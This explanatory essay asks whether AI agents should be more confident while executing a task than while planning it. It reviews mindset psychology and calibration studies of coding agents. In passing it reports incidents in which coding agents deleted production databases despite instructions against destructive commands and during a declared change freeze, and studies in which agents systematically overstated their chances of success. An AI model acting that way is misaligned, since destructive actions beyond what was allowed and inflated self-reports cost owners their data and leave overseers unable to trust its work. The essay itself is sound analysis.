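# Should AI agents hold different confidence levels when planning and when executing?

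## The phases of an agent's work and what confidence means in each

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by running commands, editing files, reading the results and choosing the next step. At any point someone can ask it how likely it is to succeed. Psychology experiments suggest that people judge their own chances fairly realistically while they are deciding whether to pursue a goal, and more optimistically once they have decided. Should an AI agent also be realistic when planning and more confident when executing, or should its confidence depend only on the evidence?

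Suppose a company asks a coding agent to move its customer orders from one database system, MySQL, to another, PostgreSQL, over a weekend. On Friday the agent reads the request and looks through the code that uses the database. It finds forty tables and some old date columns with odd values, puts the chance of a clean migration at 70%, and takes the task. It then plans to copy the data to a scratch database, convert the tables there, run the website's tests against the copy, and switch the live site over at 3 a.m. on Sunday. On Saturday the new system rejects several thousand rows because of the dates, so the agent writes a fix and carries on. On Sunday it makes the switch, checks that the old and new databases hold the same number of rows, and tells the company that the migration is complete.

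### The Rubicon model

The best-known account of how people move through such a sequence places its main division at the moment of decision. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer (1987) argued in *Thought Contents and Cognitive Functioning in Motivational versus Volitional States of Mind* that people need an accurate view of reality before they decide, because they have to judge what a goal is worth and how likely they are to reach it. After deciding, they turn to when and how to act, and become "narrow-minded partisans of their plans of action". The account is called the Rubicon model, after the river that Julius Caesar crossed with his army, committing himself to civil war.

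Achtziger and Gollwitzer (2018), in *Motivation and Volition in the Course of Action*, set out the full model, which has four phases:

1. Before the decision, people weigh their wishes by how desirable and how feasible each one is. The agent's reading on Friday, which ended in the 70%, belongs here.
2. Between decision and action, they work out when, where and how to act. This is the agent's list of steps, with the switch at 3 a.m.
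3. During action, they carry out the plan, try harder when it gets difficult and pick the work up again after interruptions. The agent is here when it deals with the rejected rows.
4. After action, they compare the outcome with what they intended, and then drop the goal, settle for less or try again. The agent counts rows and reports.

Each phase is supposed to bring its own mindset, a way of handling information that suits the task. The deliberative mindset, which comes before the decision, is open to information and comparatively realistic. The implemental mindset, which comes with the planning after the decision, is selective and comparatively optimistic. Gollwitzer and Keller (2016) summarise the experiments in these terms in *Mindset Theory*.

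The theory predicts something different for the phase in which people act. Someone absorbed in the work should shut out doubts about the goal, the method and their own ability, but should read the cues that guide the work as accurately as possible, with no positive bias. When Achtziger and Gollwitzer wrote, nobody had tested this prediction or those for the phase after action. The 2025 edition of the chapter, by Achtziger, Doerflinger and Gollwitzer, still reviews the effects of mindsets in the weighing and planning phases. The human evidence therefore mainly compares people who are still deciding with people who have decided and are working out how to act. Using it to argue for optimism during execution goes beyond that comparison.

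### Two meanings of "planning"

"Planning" means different things in psychology and software. In the psychology research, planning comes after the decision and belongs to the optimistic phase, while in software it usually comes before anyone has committed to anything.

*Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026), which announces a feature of Google's command-line coding agent, uses our task as an example. It suggests that users ask the agent to "research how to migrate this database". In plan mode the agent can read files but cannot change the project. It checks assumptions, maps dependencies, asks the user to clarify the goal and proposes a strategy for the user to review. *Plan Mode*, JetBrains' documentation for a similar agent, tells users that they can push back on the plan's assumptions and adjust its scope before any code exists. This work includes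 both deliberation about whether the migration is a good idea and whether what we believe about the database is true, and implementation planning, such as deciding which table to convert first. The agent does both in one pass and delivers them in one document.

Other set-ups have no visible decision stage. According to Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*, an agent in the default mode starts implementing as soon as it receives a task. If there is a point where deciding gives way to acting, the user passes it by submitting the task.

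Researchers who borrow the Rubicon model sometimes place the crossing at a different point. *Explore-Execute Chain* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites the model in support of training a language model to draft a short plan and then follow it closely. But it places the crossing after planning, where execution starts, whereas Achtziger and Gollwitzer's diagram places it between deliberation and planning. The change does little harm to the paper's purpose, which was to sample many plans with little compute and carry out few of them, but it matters a great deal for confidence. An engineer who copied the original psychological model exactly would make the agent optimistic while it draws up its plan, and in plan mode the user relies on that plan to decide whether to go ahead.

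Detailed planning may also influence the decision itself. Achtziger and Gollwitzer report an experiment in which undecided people made their choice sooner if they planned their later actions first.

The useful contrast, then, is between deciding whether to do a task and carrying it out. Anything that bears on whether to do the task is part of deciding, even when it happens in a phase labelled "plan", and everything else, including working out how to do the task, is part of carrying it out.

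### Putting numbers on confidence

A credence is the probability an agent assigns to a claim, such as "this attempt will succeed". For a language model, it is usually a number the model writes when asked. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses words like "belief" and "commitment" as "operational descriptions of measured model behaviour and internal representations". This usage is enough for comparing an agent's 70% with actual outcomes, whether or not the number reflects a belief in any deeper sense.

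A credence always rests on some body of information. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, build this into their definition. For a task $t$ and a model $M$, the quantity they ask for is

$$P(\text{agent}_M \text{ succeeds on } t \mid \mathcal{I}),$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is whatever is available when they ask: the task description at the start, a partial record of the work in the middle, the finished work at the end.

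To see how to score such numbers, suppose the agent gives five migrations a 90% chance of success and another five a 60% chance. Four of the first five succeed, and two of the second five.

An agent is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often its claims turn out true, so about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability should be true. Here the 90% claims came true 80% of the time and the 60% claims 40% of the time, so the agent is miscalibrated. Overconfidence is the amount by which an agent's average stated probability exceeds its success rate. This agent's average forecast was 75% and six of the ten migrations succeeded, so it was overconfident by 15 percentage points.

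Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate across groups of forecasts with similar confidence, weighted by group size and ignoring the sign of each gap. Here the two groups are the same size and have gaps of 0.10 and 0.20, so the error is 0.15. If the agent had been overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other, the gaps would have partly cancelled in the overconfidence figure but not in this one. The result also depends on how the forecasts are grouped.

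The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast of success adds 0.01 to the total if the migration succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. The squared differences for the ten migrations sum to 2.25, for a score of 0.225.

AUROC measures discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to successes than to failures. It is the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher forecast, with ties counting half. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. The success has the higher forecast in 12 and ties in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. Chance would give 0.5.

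The measures can give conflicting results. This table compares the agent's scores with those of two other agents on the same ten migrations, one that lowers the agent's two numbers to the true rates and one that gives 60% every time.

| Forecasts | Overconfidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 15 points | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
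| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

The forecaster who always answers 60% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose which migration to worry about. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about constant forecasts in general. The overconfident agent has a better Brier score than this forecaster.

AUROC measures only how forecasts are ranked. If an agent became ten points more confident about every task when it started work, its AUROC would not change, so anyone looking for an effect of phase has to measure calibration, and do so separately for each phase. Lin and colleagues require estimates to be calibrated at every checkpoint of a run, because an agent that is underconfident early and overconfident late can seem well calibrated when its estimates are pooled. Late checkpoints also include only the runs that lasted that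 long, which complicates the analysis.

### Four things an agent can be confident about

The 70% on Friday was confidence that the attempt would succeed, which is easy to confuse with confidence in the separate steps. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that each have a 50% chance of success, so an agent that states 50% for each is perfectly calibrated. The whole run succeeds half the time if both steps need the same coin toss to land heads, but never if one needs heads and the other needs tails. Multiplying the two confidences gives 25% in both cases, which is wrong.

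An agent can also be more or less confident that its plan's factual premises are true. The migration plan assumes that the agent's address for the scratch database really leads to a scratch database. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) describes a case where this kind of premise was false. A developer reported that a Claude Opus 5 coding agent, while repairing the structure of a personal project's database, ran a comparison command and supplied the live database where the tool expected a disposable one. The tool dropped all 22 tables. The developer had given the agent access to the live system, so the error was in which database the agent supplied.

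Confidence can also be about whether an action is permitted and wanted. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports on a coding agent that deleted a production database (the one in live use) despite instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier case in which an agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. An agent in that position could be 99% sure that its command will work, and be right, but it still should not run it. An action can also be permitted but not wanted. For example, the company may have allowed the agent to delete the old MySQL tables but still prefer to keep them for a month.

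Some researchers now measure whether agents ask at the right time separately from whether they succeed. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests when agents should ask before acting. Some of its scenarios vary risky-sounding wording and the actual stakes independently, to show which one an agent reacts to. Ten models agreed only moderately on what to do across the benchmark, with an agreement statistic of 0.635, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent reports several uncertainty signals at every step, and some tasks are labeled for whether the goal was underspecified, separately from whether the run succeeded.

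Finally, an agent can be confident that finished work is correct. On Friday, the agent could only predict how work it had yet to do would turn out, but on Sunday it can inspect the database. The row counts match, which is some evidence that the work is correct, but they would also match if the fix had shifted every order date by a day.

These credences can differ widely at the same moment. On Saturday night the agent might be 85% sure of a clean migration, 99% sure that it is working on the scratch copy, and 50% sure that the company wants the old tables gone. Averaging the three would hide the 50%, the only one that should lead the agent to stop and ask. Lin and colleagues note that an agent should resolve an ambiguous request by asking the user and a missing fact by looking it up, and a single score doesn't show which is needed.

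### Three readings of the question

People who say an agent should hold different confidence levels when planning and when executing may mean quite different things.

They may mean that the agent will know more by then. Suppose that 90% of the migrations that end well pass the tests on the scratch copy, and so do 30% of those that end badly. If the tests pass, the Friday figure of 70% should rise to

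$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.3} = 0.875,$$

and if they fail it should drop to 25%. Nobody disputes this. A fair comparison does require that both numbers answer the same question, though. The Friday figure has to be the chance of success *if the agent makes the attempt*; otherwise it will go up on acceptance simply because the agent might have turned the job down.

They may instead mean that the credence should differ between phases even though the evidence is the same. For example, the agent says 70% one minute before accepting the task and 80% one minute after, having learned nothing in between. This reading, phase-dependent credence, is the closest to the human experiments. Gollwitzer's *Why We Thought That Action Mind-Sets Affect Illusions of Control* describes people who judged their control over the same light differently depending on whether they had just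 weighed a personal problem or planned a personal project.

Or they may mean that moving from planning to execution should change the rules for acting on a credence, but not the credence itself. The agent might start a migration only at 60% or above and, once under way, abandon it only below 30%. If the rejected rows bring its credence down to 50% on Saturday, it continues a job it would not have started at 50%, and it still reports 50%. Philosophers have developed versions of this idea under the names "acceptance" and "commitment". Lin and colleagues draw a related distinction between how likely a run is to fail and whether intervening now would improve the outcome. Two migrations can both have a 50% chance of success when one is still on the scratch copy and can be abandoned without loss, and the other has already moved half the live orders.

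The dispute is over whether an agent's credence should change with the phase of work, or stay fixed while its rules for acting change. The two can be hard to tell apart from the outside, since an agent that has talked itself up to 80% and an agent that holds at 50% under a rule to persist will both keep converting tables on Saturday night. But if the company asks how the work is going, the first agent would report 80% confidence and the second 50%.

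## What experiments on people deciding and acting have found

To show that deciding makes people more optimistic, an experimenter has to change the phase someone is in while keeping the evidence the same. This is hard with real decisions, because someone who has decided to move to another city has usually learned about it while deciding, and people tend to choose projects they expect to work. Researchers therefore use an exercise to put people into a deliberative or an implemental mindset, then ask for their judgement on something unrelated.

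### How researchers induce the two mindsets

The standard exercises come from Gollwitzer and Kinney (1989). *Effects of Mindset on Positive Illusions* (Taylor and Gollwitzer, 1995) describes them in detail. To induce a deliberative mindset, the experimenter asks participants to name an unresolved personal problem phrased as "Should I . . . or not?", such as whether to go to graduate school or end a relationship. Participants list the good and bad consequences of making the change, both immediate and long-term, and give a percentage for how certain each one is. They also list the difficulties they expect and the consequences of leaving things as they are.

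To induce an implemental mindset, the experimenter asks people to name a project they have already decided on and could complete within three months. They list its five most important steps and write down when, where and how they will carry out each one. Either exercise takes 30 to 40 minutes.

Following the exercise with an unrelated task has two advantages. First, a mindset is supposed to be a general way of handling information, so its effects should carry over to tasks that don't call for it. Second, because the experimenter assigns people to the exercises at random, the two groups have on average the same evidence about the new task, so different evidence does not explain a difference in their judgements. The experiments therefore do test phase-dependent credence, although in an odd way, since they measure how planning a house move changes what people believe about an unrelated object,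 such as a lamp.

The idea of carry-over came out of a failed prediction. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer had expected people to do worse on a short-term memory test while weighing a choice, because weighing is hard work, but people did better. Gollwitzer recalls that the researchers explained this by saying that undecided people are more open to information of all kinds, and he admits he worried that this was an explanation after the fact. He used it to derive new predictions, including one about control.

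### A light that nobody could control

Gollwitzer and Kinney tested that prediction with a task that Alloy and Abramson had used to study depression. On each trial, a person either presses a button or leaves it alone, then sees whether a light comes on. At the end, they state as a percentage how much control they had over the light.

Their real control depends on the difference between how often the light comes on after a press and how often it comes on without one. On a "75/75" schedule it comes on in 75% of trials either way, so

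$$P(\text{light} \mid \text{press}) - P(\text{light} \mid \text{no press}) = 0.75 - 0.75 = 0.$$

On a 25/25 schedule the difference is also zero. People who are not depressed usually notice that they have no control when the light rarely comes on, but think they have some when it comes on often.

In Gollwitzer and Kinney's first study, each participant had two boxes, both set to 75/75 or both set to 25/25. The deliberating group had to find out which box they were more successful on, and could switch boxes after each block of 20 trials. The implemental group had to fix the order of the boxes in advance and then turn on the light as often as they could. Both groups judged their control accurately on 25/25. On 75/75, the deliberating group was still fairly accurate, but the implemental group believed they had control when they didn't.

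The researchers worried that each group might have been thinking in the way that best suited its instructions. To find out which box works better, people need an accurate idea of how much control they have. When they are trying to get as many lights as possible, overestimating their control may help because they will keep trying.

So they ran another study in which everyone got the same instruction, to learn how to turn on the light, and the same single box, with 40 trials on 75/75. Only the exercise beforehand differed. One group weighed a personal problem, one planned a personal project and one did neither. The deliberators gave the lowest estimates of their control and the planners gave the highest, with the no-exercise group in between. Deliberators' estimates were lower the more their problem mattered to them, and planners' estimates were higher the more frustrated they expected to be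 if their project failed.

The deliberators gave significantly lower estimates than the group with no exercise. Taylor and Gollwitzer describe the difference between the planners and the no-exercise group as only a tendency. The experiment is therefore better evidence that deliberating reduces the illusion than that planning increases it.

Planning did have a large effect on patients with severe depression. Wulf (1991), in an unpublished master's thesis that Gollwitzer summarises, gave them the task. They judged their control to be equally low after deliberating and with no exercise, but extremely high after planning.

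Because the right answer in this task was always zero, anything that lowers people's estimates will look like realism, even if it is plain pessimism. Gollwitzer and Kinney would have needed a light that people could partly control to test whether deliberators recognised control when they had it. The 25/25 results suggest that planning does more than add a fixed amount to everyone's confidence, since the implemental group overestimated their control only when the light came on often. People in that group may have been too quick to credit themselves with a run of successes. But that comparison comes from the study with the troublesome instructions.

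### Judgements about oneself and one's risks

People have little experience with boxes of lights, so their opinions about them may be easy to shift. Taylor and Gollwitzer studied more familiar matters. In Study 1, student experimenters recruited 81 college students individually and gave each of them one of the two exercises. A class of 22 psychology students did no exercise and served as controls.

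Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to experience each of five events: a car accident, divorce, depression, a drinking problem and a mugging. They also rated the average student of their gender. Taylor and Gollwitzer subtracted each person's total for themselves from their total for the average student. A score of zero means someone thinks they are as vulnerable as their peers, and a positive score means they think they are safer.

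Study 2 had 70 participants and 31 classroom controls. It separated four risks that students considered controllable, such as divorce and addiction to prescription drugs, from four they considered uncontrollable, such as diabetes and the early death of a partner. Participants also compared themselves with the average student on 21 qualities, from cheerfulness to academic ability. Someone who claimed to be average on all 21 would score 84.

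| Measure | Deliberative | Control | Implemental | Score if "just average" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer than peers, five risks (Study 1) | 6.00 | 6.05 | 9.71 | 0 |
| Safer than peers, four controllable risks (Study 2) | 3.41 | 3.10 | 8.26 | 0 |
| Safer than peers, four uncontrollable risks (Study 2) | 2.35 | 2.97 | 5.03 | 0 |
| Self-ratings on 21 qualities (Study 2) | 95.91 | 102.90 | 111.89 | 84 |

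Planners and deliberators differed by about three-quarters of a scale point per risk in Study 1. For the controllable risks in Study 2, they differed by about 1.2 points per risk, which is a lot on a seven-point scale.

The deliberators were still optimistic. In Study 1 they rated their own risks an average of 1.2 points below the average student's, where a score near zero would have meant no optimism. They were "realistic" only compared with the planners, and didn't differ significantly on any risk measure from controls, who had done no exercise. The difference in perceived risk therefore seems to have come entirely from planning, which is nearly the reverse of what Gollwitzer and Kinney found with the light. The self-ratings in Study 2 fit the theory best, with the controls about midway between the other groups.

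Weighing an unresolved problem also put people in a bad mood, which might explain the results. When Taylor and Gollwitzer adjusted for mood statistically, the effect of mindset on perceived risk remained in both studies. Its effect on self-esteem, which they measured in Study 1, shrank considerably.

Another worry is that unresolved problems may be harder than settled projects. Two coders rated 20 of each, without knowing which group each one came from, and found no difference in complexity, desirability or feasibility. This is reassuring, but a sample of 40 could easily miss a modest difference.

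Taylor and Gollwitzer also wanted to know whether people deliberate so evenly when nobody gives them a list to fill in. In Study 3, they asked male students in Munich to think about a personal matter in their own way and then write down what they had thought. The 26 who were still undecided weighed both sides unprompted, reporting an average of 1.65 thoughts about good consequences and 1.85 about bad ones. The other participants had already decided, and they thought mostly about good consequences. The undecided students thought much less about whether they could succeed than about whether the outcome was worth having. Of the seven thoughts they reported on average, only about 0.3 concerned whether the thing could be done. The researchers suggest that students may have named only problems they were sure they could solve.

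### Forecasts compared with outcomes

Few of the mindset experiments have compared people's judgments with outcomes, which is the only way to measure calibration. A student who thinks she is less likely than her peers to be mugged may be right. If students in a group generally think this about themselves, that suggests someone is mistaken, but it doesn't show who or by how much.

In *Preferred Difficulty and Subjective Probability in Different Action Phases*, Puca (2001) offered people a choice of test materials and interrupted them either before they chose or immediately afterwards. This is close to comparing an agent just before and just after it accepts a task. In one experiment, participants then predicted how well they would do on a task. Those who had already chosen overestimated their chances of success by more than those who had not, although both groups performed equally well. The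 undecided people also relied more on their past performance, which may be why their predictions were more accurate.

Gagné and Lydon (2001) asked people to forecast whether their romantic relationships would last. According to Gollwitzer's summary, people in a deliberative mindset forecast more accurately than people in an implemental one, especially over the long term, without being pessimistic. If their forecasts were no more pessimistic on average, they were probably better at telling which relationships would last and which would not. An agent could not improve at this by subtracting ten points from every forecast.

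Hügelschäfer and Achtziger (2014), in *On confident men and rational women*, compared people's confidence with their actual performance. The implemental mindset raised confidence in both sexes. Men were overconfident in the deliberative mindset and more overconfident in the implemental one. Women were underconfident in the deliberative mindset and judged their performance more accurately in the implemental one.

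One would expect this if the mindset raises or lowers confidence without improving people's judgment. Suppose two people each get 60% of their answers right, but one estimates 50% and the other 70%. Adding ten points to both makes the first estimate accurate and the second less accurate. Whether more confidence after a decision is a mistake therefore depends on how confident the person was before.

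Hügelschäfer and Achtziger also tested anchoring, the tendency to make estimates too close to an irrelevant number one has just seen. Men followed the number more closely in the implemental mindset, while women showed no difference. The mindset seems to have affected more than optimism, at least in men.

### Bettors before and after placing a bet

Knox and Inkster (1968) studied a real decision with a clear moment of commitment, betting at a racetrack. They asked bettors about their horse's chances either just before or just after they placed their bets. *More On Cognitive Dissonance and Markets* (DePalma, 2007) quotes the psychologist Robert Cialdini's account that people were much more confident just after betting than just before, even though the horse, track and competitors were the same.

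Unlike the people in the mindset experiments, the bettors were judging the very thing they had decided on. The usual explanation is also different. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people are uncomfortable about the attractions of the options they rejected, and relieve the discomfort by thinking better of the one they chose. The added confidence can't help the bettors reach their goal, because they can't affect the race after placing their bets. Similarly, an agent might become more optimistic after accepting a task without working any better as a result.

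In *Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair*, Walker, Arrowood and Younger (1977) repeated the study with games of chance at the Canadian National Exhibition. They interviewed some visitors just before they committed to play and others just after, and reported strong support for Knox and Inkster's reasoning. However, the two groups were different people, and the experimenters could not randomly assign who had already bet. Some of those interviewed beforehand may have been less sure and might have gone on to change their minds.

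Brownstein, Read and Simon (2004) avoided this by following the same people through a simulated race. Each person rated every horse's chances three times before betting and once afterwards. According to a summary by Mad Barn, a company that sells horse feed supplements, people's ratings of the horse they eventually chose were already rising before they bet. This fits poorly with the idea of a sudden shift at the moment of decision. If confidence builds as people lean towards an option, some of the optimism may already be there when they decide, which is when they should be most even-handed under the Rubicon model.

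Mindsets may still influence how much people raise their opinion of an option after choosing it and lower their opinion of the one they rejected. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones (2002) studied this shift. In Gollwitzer's account, an implemental mindset increased it and a deliberative mindset reduced it.

### How well the findings hold up

Most participants in these experiments were students, and the exercise may need a problem that they really care about. Participants in Taylor and Gollwitzer's first two studies were mostly in their final year and facing important decisions about careers and relationships. The effects were weaker in pilot studies with first- and second-year students, apparently because fewer of them had anything important to decide.

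The control groups were a more serious problem. Taylor and Gollwitzer tested the controls together in a classroom, because their questionnaires took only ten minutes, but tested everyone else individually. They later wrote that this may have been a "false economy", because the different settings could have affected the answers. The control group in Study 1 also had 18 women and only 4 men. The finding that deliberators were no more realistic about risk than controls depends on these groups, so it is less reliable than the comparison between deliberators and planners, who followed the same procedure.

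Keller and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Mindsets Affect Risk Perception and Risk-Taking Behavior*, repeated Study 2 with better controls. They randomly assigned 114 high school students to three groups and tested them all in the same setting. The control group searched for the letter "m" in a Czech text, which hardly any of the German students could read. The researchers printed the risk questionnaire in a different font on thicker paper so that it would look like a separate survey. Students who had planned a project were again more optimistic about their own risks than students who had deliberated, and again it mattered whether they could control the risk.

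This study is the best evidence that the effect on optimism is repeatable, but it was not large and one of the original authors ran it. Keller and Gollwitzer chose a sample size that gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.69 standard deviations, the size they expected from the earlier work. A study of that size would often miss a much smaller effect. There seems to be no preregistered direct replication by an independent team, and no meta-analysis of the effect of mindsets on optimism. Results for related outcomes are mixed. For example, Rahn, Jaudas and Achtziger (2016) found no difference in risk-taking between mindsets.

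Some experiments suggest that the implemental mindset may not inherently make people optimistic. In *The Effects of an Implemental Mind-Set on Attitude Strength*, Henderson, de Liver and Gollwitzer asked students whether the government should be allowed to read foreigners' email. Half of the students had just chosen a topic for another task, and half had yet to choose. The odds of taking a completely one-sided position were about four times as high among those who had chosen. With 18 students in each group, the result barely reached statistical significance.

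The decision made students' views more extreme but not more favourable, since the one-sided position could be for or against. Planning may strengthen whatever view people already lean towards, which would usually produce optimism because most people think well of themselves and their prospects. If so, planning might make an agent that leaned towards pessimism more pessimistic.

In *Mindset and Relationship Illusions* (2001), Gagné and Lydon found that planning a goal unrelated to their relationship gave people a more idealised view of their partners, but mindset had a different effect when the goal concerned the relationship.

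This research began with the illusion of control, and a well-known finding about that illusion has since failed under careful testing. Psychologists long believed that letting people choose, say, their own lottery numbers makes them feel more likely to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) expected to find a robust effect, but found that choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted unless it actually improved their chances. Where choice did seem to matter, some participants had already believed that identical options were different. They did not test mindsets or use the box with the light, so Gollwitzer and Kinney's result still stands. But Gollwitzer and Kinney's experiments are small and more than thirty years old, so their result might also fail if tested as carefully.

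The clearest reported failure to replicate involved a real decision. According to Keller and Gollwitzer, Weinstein and Lyon (1999) studied people considering whether to test their homes for radon, a radioactive gas. Those who had decided to test felt more at risk than those who were undecided, whereas mindset theory suggests they would feel safer. Keller and Gollwitzer reply that deciding to protect yourself is different from planning an unrelated project, which is how experimenters normally induce the implemental mindset.

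That reply is reasonable. A second is that people who worry about radon are more likely to decide to test for it, so the worry may well have come before the decision. But the first reply also limits what the laboratory experiments can show. A company that asks its agent about a database migration wants to know about that migration, and when people judge the thing they have decided on, their reasons for the decision also affect their confidence.

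## How confident AI agents are before, during and after a task

Several teams have asked AI agents to estimate their probability of success at different points in the same task. The agents were overconfident at nearly every point, but the teams disagree about whether confidence rises or falls as the task goes on.

### Estimates from a second agent

Kaddour and colleagues ran GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as coding agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. Other agents running on the same model made the confidence estimates. These agents could read files but not run the tests.

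One of these observers saw only the task and the code as it stood before the attempt. Another read the record of the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the attempt's steps. A third saw the finished patch, which contained the coding agent's changes. The table gives their average estimates.

| Model | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
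| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Confidence fell throughout the run, then jumped when the observer saw a finished patch. Claude's 17% is the only figure in the table that is too low.

Confidence fell in successful runs as well as failed ones, and the averages for the two groups stayed within five points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points). A company that stopped its agent whenever confidence dropped would have stopped good and bad runs alike.

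Seeing the finished patch didn't help observers tell successes from failures either. AUROC was higher before the attempt than after it for all three models (0.62 vs. 0.58 for GPT, 0.53 vs. 0.51 for Gemini and 0.64 vs. 0.55 for Claude). None of these differences is statistically significant, and with 100 tasks the estimates are imprecise. GPT's 0.62, for example, could plausibly be anything from 0.50 to 0.75.

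Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch distracts the observer from how hard the task is. One task involved a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. The observer who saw only the task gave it a 45% chance of success, because the coding agent would have to know the exact name of an internal setting without being able to look it up. The observer who saw the patch thought the logic looked sound and gave it 82%, but the patch failed.

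### Does looking for bugs add information?

Kaddour and colleagues also told some reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate. This reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points and improved calibration over the ordinary review for all three models. But when agents are this overconfident, any instruction that lowers their confidence will improve their calibration. The experiments with the uncontrollable light had the same problem.

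The researchers compared how far the reviewers' estimates fell for working and failing patches, to test whether looking for bugs helped them tell the two apart. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for working patches and 12 for failing ones, so the instruction to find bugs had made it less confident overall but hardly better at distinguishing them.

Simple recalibration with Platt scaling did this job much better. The method fits a curve that converts an agent's stated probabilities into more realistic ones. It cut GPT's expected calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding review. However, recalibration can't identify which patches are bad. GPT's original estimates barely separated good patches from bad ones, so most of the improvement must have come from moving all the estimates towards the 35% success rate.

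Looking for bugs did seem to help the other two models distinguish working patches from failing ones. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for working patches and 18 for failing ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16, though neither model's difference is statistically significant. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a small, sensible-looking change to a library website an 85% chance of working. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would still leave out the new field, and gave the patch, which did fail, a 25% chance. The bug-finding reviews cost more than twice as much as the ordinary ones.

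### Estimates from the agent doing the work

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments in which models estimated their own chances of success. In the first, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python problems, and separately tried to solve them. All overestimated their success rate, though most did better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model might otherwise have solved the problem before making its forecast.

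In the second experiment, each model received nine programming contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. Barkan and colleagues chose the problems so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. With each decision, the model estimated its probability of success, and it could see the results of its earlier contracts.

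The model's decisions were roughly rational given its estimates. Nearly all of them fitted a simple rule, in which the model accepted contracts above a cut-off probability and declined those below it, with a separate cut-off for each level of accumulated winnings. The choices were also consistent with maximising expected utility while being somewhat averse to risk. Some of this caution may have come from the instructions, which told the model to decline contracts it wasn't confident about.

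The problem was that the models overestimated their chances of success. A model that puts its chance at 80% expects to gain 60 cents from a contract, but if its real chance is 50%, its average gain is zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its losses to accept only about half the contracts and started making money, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. All the models remained overconfident.

If agents act on the probabilities they state, then inflating those probabilities to make the agents more optimistic during execution will also change which risks they take.

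In the third experiment, agents worked on 499 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls (single actions such as running a command) for each. After every call, the agent estimated its chance of eventually solving the problem. Barkan and colleagues tested five OpenAI and five Claude configurations, the newest using GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they got to know each problem, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first because they quickly gained confidence on problems they would solve. But they also gained confidence, more slowly, on problems they would fail, and eventually their discrimination fell below where it had started. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

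The Sonnet results most resemble the human pattern. Successful runs finishing early and dropping out of the average can't explain them, because the researchers carried each finished run's last estimate forward to the remaining steps. But by the later steps the agent had new evidence from reading the code, writing a fix and perhaps seeing some tests pass, and it may simply have given that evidence too much weight.

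### Why confidence fell in one study and rose in the other

The two coding studies differ in almost every way that could matter.

| | Kaddour and colleagues | Barkan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the estimate | A separate agent on the same model | The agent doing the work |
| How often | Three times during the run | After every tool call |
| What the question draws attention to | Whether the approach is sound, signs of confusion | The chance of success with the remaining tool calls |
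| Tasks | 100 from SWE-bench Pro | 499 from SWE-bench Verified |
| Models | GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | Older OpenAI and Claude models, up to GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 |

The questions probably explain part of the disagreement. An observer asked to look for signs of confusion in half-finished work will usually find some, because even successful runs contain failed commands and dead ends. Barkan's agents, by contrast, had instructions saying that 70 calls were more than the task strictly needed. They also answered the same question repeatedly in one conversation, and having just said 80% may make an agent less likely to say 50%.

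Models did not generally favour their own work when Kaddour and colleagues had them review each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT was more confident in its own patches (74% on average) than in Gemini's (51%), but Gemini was more confident in GPT's patches (91%) than in its own (72%).

SWE-bench Pro is also the harder of the two collections, so its runs may contain more visible signs of trouble. The choice of model matters too, since the Claude and OpenAI models in Barkan's study behaved differently under identical conditions. Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

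### Confidence at the moment of acting

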